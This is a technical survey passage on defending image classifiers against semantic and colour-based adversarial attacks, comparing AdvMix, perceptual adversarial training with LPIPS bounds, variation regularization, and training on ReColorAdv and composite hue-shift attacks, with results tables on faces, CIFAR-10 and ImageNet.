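The experiments used small networks trained to recognize four facial attributes in images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. One attribute was smiling, and the paper leaves the other three unnamed because of their sensitive connotations. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the attack. Random mixing uses random fine styles without a search, and AdvMix is the full method.

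| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 96.5% / 40.4% | 90.2% / 18.6% | 83.5% / 3.3% | 78.1% / 0.2% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 95.3% / 48.9% | 91.1% / 60.9% | 81.4% / 52.9% | 76.6% / 9.7% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 95.2% / 45.0% | 89.3% / 56.2% | 79.5% / 62.7% | 74.4% / 5.7% |
| Random mixing | 96.7% / 39.4% | 90.4% / 23.5% | 84.5% / 3.2% | 76.4% / 0.4% |
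| AdvMix | 97.6% / 84.3% | 92.3% / 74.6% | 85.7% / 69.6% | 79.5% / 48.0% |

L-infinity training helps on all four tasks, and helps greatly on two. The smile detector trained at 4/255 keeps 67% of its clean accuracy, compared with 21% for the standard detector. AdvMix does even better and raises clean accuracy by one to two points. Random mixing gives almost no protection, so AdvMix's benefit comes from the search during training.

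Gowal and colleagues' result conflicts with those of Qiu and colleagues and of Poursaeed and colleagues, whose Lp-trained models kept about a tenth of their clean accuracy. The attackers in those two studies had more freedom. Qiu and colleagues' SemanticAdv can set every entry of a feature map, and Poursaeed and colleagues edit coarse layers and noise as well as fine styles, while Gowal and colleagues' attacker stays close to fine styles sampled at random from StyleGAN. The tasks, networks and image sizes also differ, so the cause of the conflict remains uncertain. Still, Lp training can clearly protect against attribute edits that are mostly changes of colour.

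### Edits that change the right answer

AdvMix depends on the assumption that z⊥ has no bearing on the label:

$$P(y\mid z_\parallel,z_\perp)=P(y\mid z_\parallel)$$

Whether this holds depends on the task. Fine styles are irrelevant to a smile detector but largely determine hair colour, so the same training would teach a hair-colour classifier to ignore hair colour.

Gowal and colleagues kept the coarse layers fixed because these may affect the label. Poursaeed and colleagues disagree, arguing that coarse changes of style do not alter a label such as gender. But they also report that style edits can add or remove objects in a scene, and new furniture could turn a dining room into a conference room. Three workers labelled each of their 4,800 attacked images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 98.7% of the style edits and 99.7% of the noise edits. This suggests that short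 searches like theirs usually preserve the label, but a longer search against a defended model might produce larger edits.

With faces, it is even less clear that an edit preserves the correct label. Joshi and colleagues' AttGAN attacks on the gender classifier could add a moustache, which might well change a person's answer too, and nobody labelled the attacked images. In face verification, an edit must preserve the person's identity. Qiu and colleagues chose 17 attributes that they considered safe to edit, then showed people pairs of original and attacked images and asked which looked more reasonable. People picked the attacked image in 39% to 45% of trials, depending on the attack's threshold. A rate of 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. The researchers did not ask whether both images showed the same person.

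### Attributes that the generator cannot control

Training in attribute space covers only the edits the generator can make. Joshi and colleagues found attributes hard to separate, and their Fader Networks with several controls were difficult to train. Chaining single-attribute networks avoided this but blurred the images.

Rare variations are a milder problem, because a search can find them. Gowal and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits coloured red, green or blue. They trained StyleGAN on digits, 99.9% of which were red, then used it to train a linear classifier. With random mixing, the classifier scored 53.6% on test digits of all three colours, because few of its training images were green or blue. AdvMix, which searches for colours that the classifier gets wrong, raised this to 85.0%. When the three colours were equally common, random mixing did slightly better than AdvMix,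 scoring 88.6% against 85.1%. The search can't find colours that the generator never learned.

In *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2020) apply the same min-max approach to variations that the designer must anticipate and specify in advance. They report better robustness to object changes, geometric transformations and common corruptions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a variant of CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids.

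### Optimized edits and fixed sets of edited images

An optimized attack searches for the worst edit for each image and model. A fixed set of edited images, such as street photographs re-rendered at night, is the same for every model and measures average accuracy over the edits its makers chose. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two. Joshi and colleagues' gender classifier scored 81% under the worst of ten random edits to age, chubbiness and skin tone, but 1% when the attacker optimized the same three controls. A high score on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a model will score well under an optimized attack.

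The same distinction applies to edits made with diffusion models. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate attacks that use the diffusion model's gradients from those that use the model only to generate images. Asking for "the same car in fog" and taking the first result resembles a test on a fixed set of images, whereas changing the latent to raise the classifier's loss is an optimized attack.

The tests of defended models above date from 2019 to 2021 and use StarGAN or StyleGAN, so their results may not carry over to diffusion edits. Adapting AdvMix to diffusion models would also take some work, because StyleGAN's layers roughly separate coarse content from fine colour, while DDIM inversion gives a single array of noise with no ready-made part that a designer could treat as irrelevant to the label.

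## Perceptual adversarial training against unseen attacks

Training on StyleGAN edits prepares a classifier only for changes that the generator can make. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover many kinds of change at once, including kinds the designer has not thought of, by training on every change that people cannot see. An automated search can't check what people see, so their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), uses images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original instead. PAT protects against small recolourings better than Lp training does, but it doesn't help against large hue shifts.

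### The LPIPS distance

To compute LPIPS, one passes two images through a neural network and compares the activations inside it. At each position in a layer, the network produces a vector with one number per channel, and each channel responds to a particular pattern. LPIPS scales every such vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts. It then divides each layer's numbers by the square root of the layer's size, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x):

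$$\phi(x)=\Big(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\Big),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here ĝ_l(x) is the scaled output of layer l, and w_l and h_l are that layer's width and height. The original LPIPS also weights the channels to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights.

When LPIPS uses AlexNet, an early image classifier, it compares activations from five layers. None of these activations is negative, so two scaled activation vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart. Each layer then adds at most 2 to the squared distance, so the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. If a change affects all layers and positions equally, a distance of 0.5 means that every vector turns by about 13 degrees, and a distance of 1 means about 26 degrees.

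### Whether the distance tracks what people see

The study that measured ReColorAdv's visibility also tested LPIPS. Participants made 14,000 same-or-different judgements on 2,800 pairs of ImageNet-100 images, which came from seven attacks at three bounds each. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance for an attack with the share of its pairs that participants called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. A standard ResNet-50 did almost as well, and even an untrained network tracked the judgements better than L2 distance did.

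The correlation is between averages, so it shows that LPIPS ranks attacks well by visibility. It is weaker evidence that LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a particular image.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the study to choose test bounds at which different attacks would be about equally visible. At the medium bounds, which they used for their ImageNet-100 tests, participants noticed between 11% and 17% of the L-infinity, L2, JPEG and StAdv changes, but 42% of the ReColorAdv changes.

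### The training attack

PAT keeps the min-max formula of adversarial training and changes only the set that the inner attack may search, which is now every image x̃ with d(x̃, x) ≤ ε. An L-infinity attacker can enforce the bound by moving each channel value back to its limit, but an LPIPS bound has no such simple rule. Laidlaw and colleagues' Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) turns the bound into a penalty:

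$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\Big(\max_{i\neq y}z_i(\tilde x)-z_y(\tilde x)\Big)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here z_i is the score of class i, so the first term grows as a wrong class's score overtakes the right one's. The penalty is zero inside the bound and proportional to the excess outside it.

The attacker follows the gradient of this expression and controls the LPIPS length of each step by first making a small trial move along the gradient to measure how fast the distance grows. If a trial move of L2 length 0.1 raises LPIPS by 0.02, a step of 0.5 in LPIPS needs an L2 length of about 2.5. The steps shrink from ε to about a tenth of ε over the run. The full attack starts the search with λ at 0.01 and repeats it at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, moving to the next value only if the image is still outside the bound. It then pulls any image that remains outside back to the limit.

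That is too slow for training, so PAT uses Fast-LPA, a single run of ten steps that raises λ from 1 to 10. Fast-LPA makes no final correction, so some training images lie outside the bound. When the classifier supplies the LPIPS activations, ten steps need 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with 10 of each for PGD. Self-bounded PAT took about 12 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and five days on four cards for ImageNet-100.

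In self-bounded PAT, the network being trained also measures the perceptual distance between images, so the distance changes as the network learns. In AlexNet-bounded PAT, a separate, pretrained AlexNet measures the distance, which stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues set the bound at 0.5 for self-bounded PAT and 1 for AlexNet-bounded PAT, because AlexNet gives larger distances for the same images.

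### Results against attacks that PAT did not train on

All the models in the table are ResNet-50s. The CIFAR-10 union covers the L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks, and the ImageNet-100 union adds JPEG. The last column gives accuracy under LPA, which is not part of the union, with an AlexNet bound of 0.5.

| Test set | Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
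|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
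| ImageNet-100 | standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

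Most of the gain in union accuracy comes from StAdv. Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy against the hardest single attack, which on CIFAR-10 is StAdv for both Lp-trained models. PAT raises accuracy under StAdv from under 8% to 46.4% and 64.5%, but somewhat reduces resistance to pixel changes. L-infinity changes then become the hardest of the four attacks. The AlexNet-bounded model has 28.7% accuracy against them and 27.8% union accuracy, so it also withstands the other attacks on nearly every image it classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack.

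The gain against recolouring is smaller but clear. On CIFAR-10, the self-bounded model keeps 86% of its clean accuracy under ReColorAdv and the AlexNet-bounded one keeps 94%, compared with 63% for both Lp-trained models. On ImageNet-100, the PAT models keep 62% and 54%, compared with 46% and 41% for the Lp-trained models. On CIFAR-10, PAT also beats training on ReColorAdv, which gives 65.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect the reason is that PAT trains on larger changes. A model trained on ReColorAdv at twice the test bound reached 81.2%, which supports this.

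On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 12.4 points lower than with standard training for the self-bounded model and 23.2 points lower for the AlexNet-bounded one. Part of the gap between the two models arises because the self-bounded model trained on attacks only for images it already classified correctly. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every training image instead, its clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5% and its union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%. Manifold regularization, a competing defense that uses no adversarial examples, reached a union accuracy of 21.2% at 72.1% clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, the AlexNet-bounded model has slightly higher clean accuracy than the L2-trained one and twice its union accuracy.

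### How much depends on the size of the bound

PAT's advantage disappears quickly when the training limit shrinks. Lowering the self-bounded limit from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.9% to 4.9%. Keeping the limit at 0.5 but pulling training images that exceed it back inside cuts accuracy almost as much, to 5.8%. The published result therefore depends partly on the training attack exceeding its own limit.

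The same holds for AlexNet-bounded PAT. At a bound of 0.7, its union accuracy is 16.7% and its clean accuracy is 80.0%. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, tried a bound of 0.5 and got 2.1% union accuracy and 86.6% clean accuracy, which is no better than L2 training.

The reason is probably that the test attacks lie at about the edge of the larger bound. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 test attacks averaged an AlexNet distance of 1.13 from the originals, 13% beyond the training bound of 1. Measured with a PAT-trained ResNet-50, the average distance was 0.88, 76% beyond the self-bounded limit of 0.5. LPIPS also assigns similar distances to different types of attack that are similarly visible, whereas their Lp sizes vary enormously, so one moderate LPIPS bound can come close to covering them all.

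The test attacks are "unseen" only in a limited sense because, as Dai and colleagues point out, the LPIPS attack is stronger than any of them and contains a large part of them. On ImageNet-100, LPA succeeded on nearly every image where L2 changes or StAdv did. PAT's results show that training on one broad set of changes protects against narrower sets that mostly fit within it, but they give little reason to expect protection against changes far outside it.

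### PAT models against the full LPIPS attack

PAT models are still easy to fool within the LPIPS bound. Full LPA at an AlexNet bound of 0.5 leaves at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The model with 9.8% accuracy was trained at a bound of 1, twice the size of this attack. A ten-step search evidently falls far short of finding the worst image within the bound. The search method also matters a lot, since Perceptual PGD, a second attack that repeatedly takes an LPIPS-sized step and returns to the bound, leaves the same model with 26.6% accuracy.

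Accuracy under attack also depends on which network measures the perceptual distance. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked the self-bounded ImageNet-100 model with LPA. When the classifier itself measured the distance, at a bound of 0.25, the model kept at least 39.6% accuracy. When AlexNet measured it, at the roughly equivalent bound of 0.5, accuracy fell as low as 2.4%. The gap makes sense because the classifier computes its scores from its own last activations, so an attacker who has to keep those nearly unchanged has little room to change the answer. Keeping AlexNet's activations nearly unchanged still lets the attacker change the classifier's a lot.

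People would miss many of these changes, since participants in the visibility study noticed LPA at the 0.5 bound in 27% of pairs. PAT therefore falls well short of its original aim of resisting every change that people can't see.

### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS uses a neural network to compare images, so an attacker can fool it as they can other networks. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with a reference image and two altered versions, for which people and the metrics agree on which version is closer to the reference. Changes too faint to see often reversed the metrics' ranking but not people's. *LipSim* (2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer metric fine-tuned on human judgments of this kind. Identical images have a DreamSim distance of 0, but across 500 ImageNet images the attack raised the average distance between an image and its altered copy to about 0.6,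 a large value for this metric.

For PAT, this means an image can look the same as the original and still lie far outside the training bound, so training never covers it. Conversely, an image that changes visibly but barely moves AlexNet's activations lies inside the bound, so PAT trains the classifier to ignore the visible change.

Several groups have built more robust perceptual metrics. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS, and *LipSim* offers a metric with a mathematical guarantee against L2 changes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that both lose much of their agreement with human judgements on unaltered images. Its own metric starts from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. After adversarial fine-tuning and some further training on human choices, this metric matches human judgements about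 as well as DreamSim does and also resists attack. Repeating PAT with a metric like this in place of AlexNet would show how much of PAT's weakness comes from the distance and how much from the ten-step search.

### Variation regularization

Dai and colleagues approach unseen attacks through theory. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of image x that the training attack may produce, and T(x) a larger set that contains S(x) and is available to the attacker at test time. Let h(x) be the vector of scores that the model gives the classes. The variation of h over a set of changes N is the greatest distance between the scores of any two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images:

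$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\;\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

Write L_S and L_T for the model's expected worst-case losses under the two sets, and let ρ limit how quickly the loss can change with the scores. Then

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,V(h,T)$$

In the proof, the worst images in S(x) and T(x) both lie in T(x), so their scores differ by no more than the greatest distance within T(x). Their losses therefore differ by at most ρ times that distance, and averaging over images gives the bound. This bound is a forerunner of the 2025 result on the losses of two different attacks.

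The designer doesn't know T, so can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an "expansion function" s exists, with V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every model the training could produce. Reducing variation over the training attack then also lowers the upper bound on variation over the unseen one. They prove that such a function exists between Lp bounds for a class of linear models. But if S(x) contains only the unaltered image, V(h, S) is zero for every model, and no such function can exist.

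For neural networks, Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 checkpoints over L-infinity and L2 changes. In each comparison, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over the larger set. This supports the assumption for pixel changes, but the measurements don't test it for a 90-degree hue rotation. A network's scores could barely change within 8/255 and still change sharply when red becomes yellow. Dai and colleagues also say that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss under unseen attacks poorly.

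The penalty follows directly from the theory. Training minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

where f is the classifier. With an Lp bound, PGD searches for both images x′ and x″ at the same time. Combined with L-infinity training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under a union of several attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. With L2 training, union accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, and clean accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 85.2%. Adding the penalty to AlexNet-bounded PAT gave these results on CIFAR-10:

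| Training bound | λ | Clean | L-infinity | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9% | 34.9% | 9.4% | 64.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

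At the larger bound, the penalty triples accuracy under LPA but adds only one point to union accuracy. It is far more useful to PAT at the smaller bound, where the model with λ at 0.1 comes within three points of the original AlexNet-bounded model's union accuracy and has 13.5 points more clean accuracy.

Almost all the table's improvement at the smaller bound comes between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a sudden jump that might not recur in another training run. The ReColorAdv figures may also be too high. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 trained at an L2 bound of 0.5 classified 66.7% of images correctly under the L2 attack, and 66.5% survived both that attack and ReColorAdv, so ReColorAdv added almost no errors. In the 2025 tests, Dai and colleagues measured 44.9% and 33.7% under ReColorAdv for larger networks with the same training bound. ResNet-18 may resist recolouring unusually well, but it seems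 more likely that the 2022 attack was weak.

### Why the LPIPS bound leaves out large hue shifts

PAT models do badly under the composite attack of Hsiung and colleagues, which shifts hue, saturation, brightness and contrast and rotates the image. When the five changes are applied in random order, the self-bounded CIFAR-10 model has 28.9% accuracy and the AlexNet-bounded one 23.4%, while the standard ResNet-50 has 59.7%. The PAT models keep 35% and 33% of their clean accuracy, compared with 36% for the L-infinity-trained model and 63% for the standard model.

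PAT's resistance to slight recolouring didn't carry over to hue rotation. Both PAT models resist ReColorAdv better than the L-infinity-trained model, but the hue attack flips 23.0% and 27.7% of their correct answers, compared with 19.3% of the L-infinity-trained model's and 14.4% of the standard model's. The AlexNet-bounded PAT model, trained with a larger bound, loses more correct answers than the self-bounded one under all five changes.

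Slight recolourings fit within the LPIPS bound partly because LPIPS gives colour little weight. *Chroma Clues* (2026) added noise to images in several colour spaces and found that noise in lightness raised LPIPS more than noise in the colour channels, apparently by a factor of about four. However, *CHROMA* (2026) found that even when noise has equal power in RGB, its LPIPS distance depends on the colour space in which it is added. Both experiments used noise, whereas ReColorAdv shifts similar colours together and preserves edges, which should disturb the network's activations even less.

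A large hue rotation is different because it also changes lightness, to which LPIPS is sensitive. Turning a red pixel yellow, for example, makes it much lighter. Any part of the network that responds to red or yellow also changes its output. The LPIPS distance probably exceeds the training bound for most strongly coloured images, though a mostly gray image may stay inside it.

A distance that measures how visible a change is should put a yellow truck far from a red one, because the difference is easy to see. Enlarging the bound enough to include the yellow truck would also include images whose true label has changed. It would also reduce clean accuracy, which had already fallen to 71.6% at a bound of 1.

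Even hue-rotated images inside the bound are not guaranteed protection, because LPA still finds images there with high loss. Fast-LPA also starts from the original image plus faint noise and changes each pixel separately, so nothing in particular steers it toward a uniform hue rotation.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) scores a change to an image by how far it points in "unsafe directions", instead of by its distance from the original. The method uses training data to find these directions for each image, and a large enough change along them would alter the true class. On ImageNet, heavy noise, blur and compression score low despite their large Lp sizes, while changes that alter the true class score high. In principle, such a measure could allow a large hue shift for a truck and forbid it for a lime, which no single LPIPS bound can do.

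## Training on the colour attacks themselves

A designer who knows which colour attack to expect can use it as the inner step of adversarial training, whereas PAT tries to prepare a classifier for changes its designer has not specified. Models trained on a colour attack resist that attack much better than Lp-trained models do. Training on small recolourings barely lowers clean accuracy, but in the only large test of training on big hue shifts, clean accuracy was 13 to 16 points below a standard model's.

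### Training on ReColorAdv alone

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ReColorAdv, using ten attack steps per image in training and 200 in testing. On CIFAR-10 they also trained a model at twice the usual colour bound of 0.06. They tested all the models at the usual bound.

| Test set | Training bound | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
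| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 92.0% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.06 | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, training on the colour attack at 0.06 lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points from the standard model's 94.8%. On ImageNet-100, colour training raises it by one point from 89.1%. L-infinity training lowers clean accuracy by about eight points on both datasets and protects less against recolouring. Accuracy under that attack is 54.5% on CIFAR-10 and 37.5% on ImageNet-100.

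The defense lowers clean accuracy only slightly, so it is worthwhile even if attacks are rare. On CIFAR-10, the model trained at 0.06 classifies more inputs correctly overall than the standard model once about 2% of them are ReColorAdv images.

Training on colour attacks probably does little harm to clean accuracy because small, smooth colour shifts resemble the changes in lighting and camera settings already present in photographs. A network can learn to tolerate them without losing useful cues, and on ImageNet-100 the recoloured images may even have served as useful extra training data. L-infinity training lowers clean accuracy more because it makes the network rely less on fine detail that would help it classify clean images.

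This would also explain why the protection is narrow. ReColorAdv can hardly add fine detail, so a network trained on it still uses such detail, which an L-infinity attack can exploit. The training also doesn't prepare the network for the moved edges of StAdv. Doubling the colour bound adds 16 points against recolouring but only four against L-infinity changes.

### Why a model trained on ReColorAdv did worse in 2019

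The original ReColorAdv experiments gave a different ranking. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 on ReColorAdv that had 88.7% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under that attack, compared with 50.6% under the same attack for their L-infinity-trained model.

The test attack is unlikely to explain why models trained on ReColorAdv scored 45.8% in one study and 65.0% in the other, because L-infinity-trained models scored about the same in both (50.6% and 54.5%). The 2019 training attack wasn't too short either, since it took 100 steps per image, ten times as many as the later study's attack.

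The rest of the training set-up is a more likely cause. Laidlaw and Feizi took a small network that had already finished ordinary training and trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the training images) on batches of half clean and half attacked images. The later study trained a much larger network, with 23.5 million parameters, for 100 epochs. A small network that sees clean images half the time can reduce its loss by doing well on those and neglecting the attacked ones.

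Other results from 2019 also suggest that the training fell short. Laidlaw and Feizi trained one model on ReColorAdv followed by an L-infinity change. It kept 19.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv alone, compared with 45.8% for a model trained only on ReColorAdv. Under the L-infinity attack alone it kept 7.5%, compared with 30.6% for a model trained only on that attack. The combined attack can produce anything that either part can, so a network that had learned to resist it should have done about as well against each part. The experiments don't separate the effects of network size, clean batches and training length. Poursaeed and colleagues also found that training on ReColorAdv beat training on PGD in their scene-recognition tests, so the 2019 ranking looks like an exception.

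### Generalized adversarial training

Hsiung and colleagues trained on their own composite attack, which optimizes shifts of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast and a small rotation in sequence. Their method, generalized adversarial training (GAT), adds an L-infinity change as a sixth step and minimizes

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\pi,\,\delta}\;L\Big(f_\theta\big(A_{\pi(6)}(\cdots A_{\pi(1)}(x_i;\delta_{\pi(1)})\cdots;\delta_{\pi(6)})\big),\,y_i\Big)$$

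where A₁ to A₆ are the six changes, δ holds their strengths, and π is the order in which the attack applies them.

The network starts from weights already trained against L-infinity changes, because GAT was unstable when started from random weights. For each batch, the method picks one order of changes for all the images, either at random or by the gradient search over orders. It then optimizes each of the six changes for seven steps, continuing even when an image already fools the network. Each image therefore takes at least 42 gradient steps, compared with seven for L-infinity training with the same number of steps per change. With random orders, training took about 16 hours on eight graphics cards for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and three days on 64 cards for ImageNet.

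In the table, "five changes" means the composite attack without the L-infinity step. Each cell lists accuracy first for a random order of the changes, then for an optimized order. The last column is accuracy under AutoAttack with L-infinity changes only. The bound is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and all the models are ResNet-50s.

| Test set | Training | Clean | Five changes | Five changes + L-infinity | L-infinity only |
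|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 95.2% | 59.7% / 44.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 87.0% | 31.5% / 21.3% | 10.8% / 3.7% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAT, random order | 82.3% | 69.9% / 66.0% | 30.0% / 18.8% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAT, optimized order | 82.1% | 69.9% / 66.6% | 32.3% / 21.8% | 41.9% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.1% | 31.2% / 20.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% |
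| ImageNet | L-infinity | 62.4% | 14.0% / 9.0% | 7.1% / 2.8% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet | GAT, random order | 60.0% | 43.5% / 38.9% | 18.5% / 11.8% | 20.9% |

With the optimized order, the random-order GAT model keeps 80% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65% on ImageNet, while the L-infinity-trained models keep 24% and 14%. On CIFAR-10, the hue attack alone flips 1.6% of the GAT model's correct answers, compared with 19.3% for the L-infinity-trained model and 14.4% for the standard one.

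The standard model does better on unaltered images, which reduces GAT's advantage. If the attacker can only make the five changes, GAT is more accurate overall once 37% of inputs are attacked on CIFAR-10, or 47% on ImageNet. An attacker who can also change individual pixels defeats the standard model completely, while GAT still classifies 12% to 22% of images correctly with the optimized order.

Most of GAT's loss in clean accuracy comes from the L-infinity training that precedes it. On ImageNet, that training lowers clean accuracy by 13.7 points and GAT lowers it by another 2.4. On CIFAR-10, the two steps lower it by 8.2 and 4.7 points. Training on colour shifts without any pixel changes might lower clean accuracy much less, as it does with ReColorAdv, but Hsiung and colleagues did not report such a model.

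GAT also reduces robustness to pixel changes. Accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 49.2% to 38.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.9% to 20.9% on ImageNet. This loss can outweigh the gain when the colour change is mild. On ImageNet, a saturation shift followed by an L-infinity change makes the GAT model misclassify 59.6% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 52.4% for the L-infinity-trained model. GAT also does worse when brightness or contrast replaces saturation, and no better with rotation. It does clearly better only with hue, where the misclassification rates are 60.9% for GAT and 72.3% for the L-infinity-trained model.

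### How far to trust the GAT results

The test attack uses the same six changes and ranges as the training attack, so these results measure protection against an attack known exactly during training. Hsiung and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which may slightly inflate the figures.

The hue search is coarse in training as well as in testing. By the paper's formula, each training step turns the hue by about 64 degrees, so the network trains on only a few widely spaced hues per image. A finer search might find hues in between that still fool it. Such gaps seem to be rare, because GAT's loss curve over the whole hue range is flatter and lower than the other models', but the paper plots these curves only for selected images.

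On ImageNet, the hue attack still flips 17.7% of the GAT model's correct answers, eleven times the rate on CIFAR-10. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because colour helps to define some ImageNet classes and GAT teaches the network to ignore it. Hsiung and colleagues report no human labelling of the attacked images, so the share of unavoidable errors is unknown. On SVHN, where a digit's colour never affects its label, GAT's clean accuracy is 93.4%, only two points below a standard model's. Under the five changes in the optimized order, its accuracy is 82.8%, compared with 68.7% for the standard model.

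### How much the search adds

Hsiung and colleagues also tested how much optimizing the colour changes helps training. They applied the five changes to the CIFAR-10 training images in random order and at random strengths, then ran ordinary L-infinity training on the altered images. The table gives the accuracy of WideResNet-34 models when the five changes are applied in random order and in optimized order. The last row is for GAT with random orders.

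| Training | Clean | Five changes |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 16.6% / 8.1% |
| TRADES, then L-infinity training on randomly changed images | 85.4% | 54.6% / 47.5% |
| GAT | 83.4% | 71.6% / 67.8% |

Random changes alone give about two thirds of GAT's improvement over TRADES under the optimized order, with no loss of clean accuracy. In the face experiments of Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, random mixing of StyleGAN styles gave almost no protection. The size of the search space probably explains the difference. Random sampling covers much of what an attacker can do with five numbers, but StyleGAN's fine styles have far more numbers, so random samples almost never land on the harmful settings.

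The starting network matters too. When the same training on randomly changed images started from a standard network, accuracy under the five changes was only 39.4% with the random order and 28.5% with the optimized order.

### Training on several attacks at once

An attacker can choose between recolouring, pixel changes and moving pixels, so a designer may want to train on all of them. One strategy picks a single attack at random for each training step. Two others run every attack on every image. Write x_i^(k) for image i after attack k, out of K attacks. The average and maximum strategies then minimize

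$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K L\big(f(x_i^{(k)}),y_i\big),\qquad L_{\max}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{k}\,L\big(f(x_i^{(k)}),y_i\big)$$

The average strategy trains on all K versions of the image, and the maximum strategy trains only on the version with the highest loss. Both must compute every version, so they take about K times as long as training on one attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried all three strategies on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks:

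| Strategy | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| Average | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| Maximum | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

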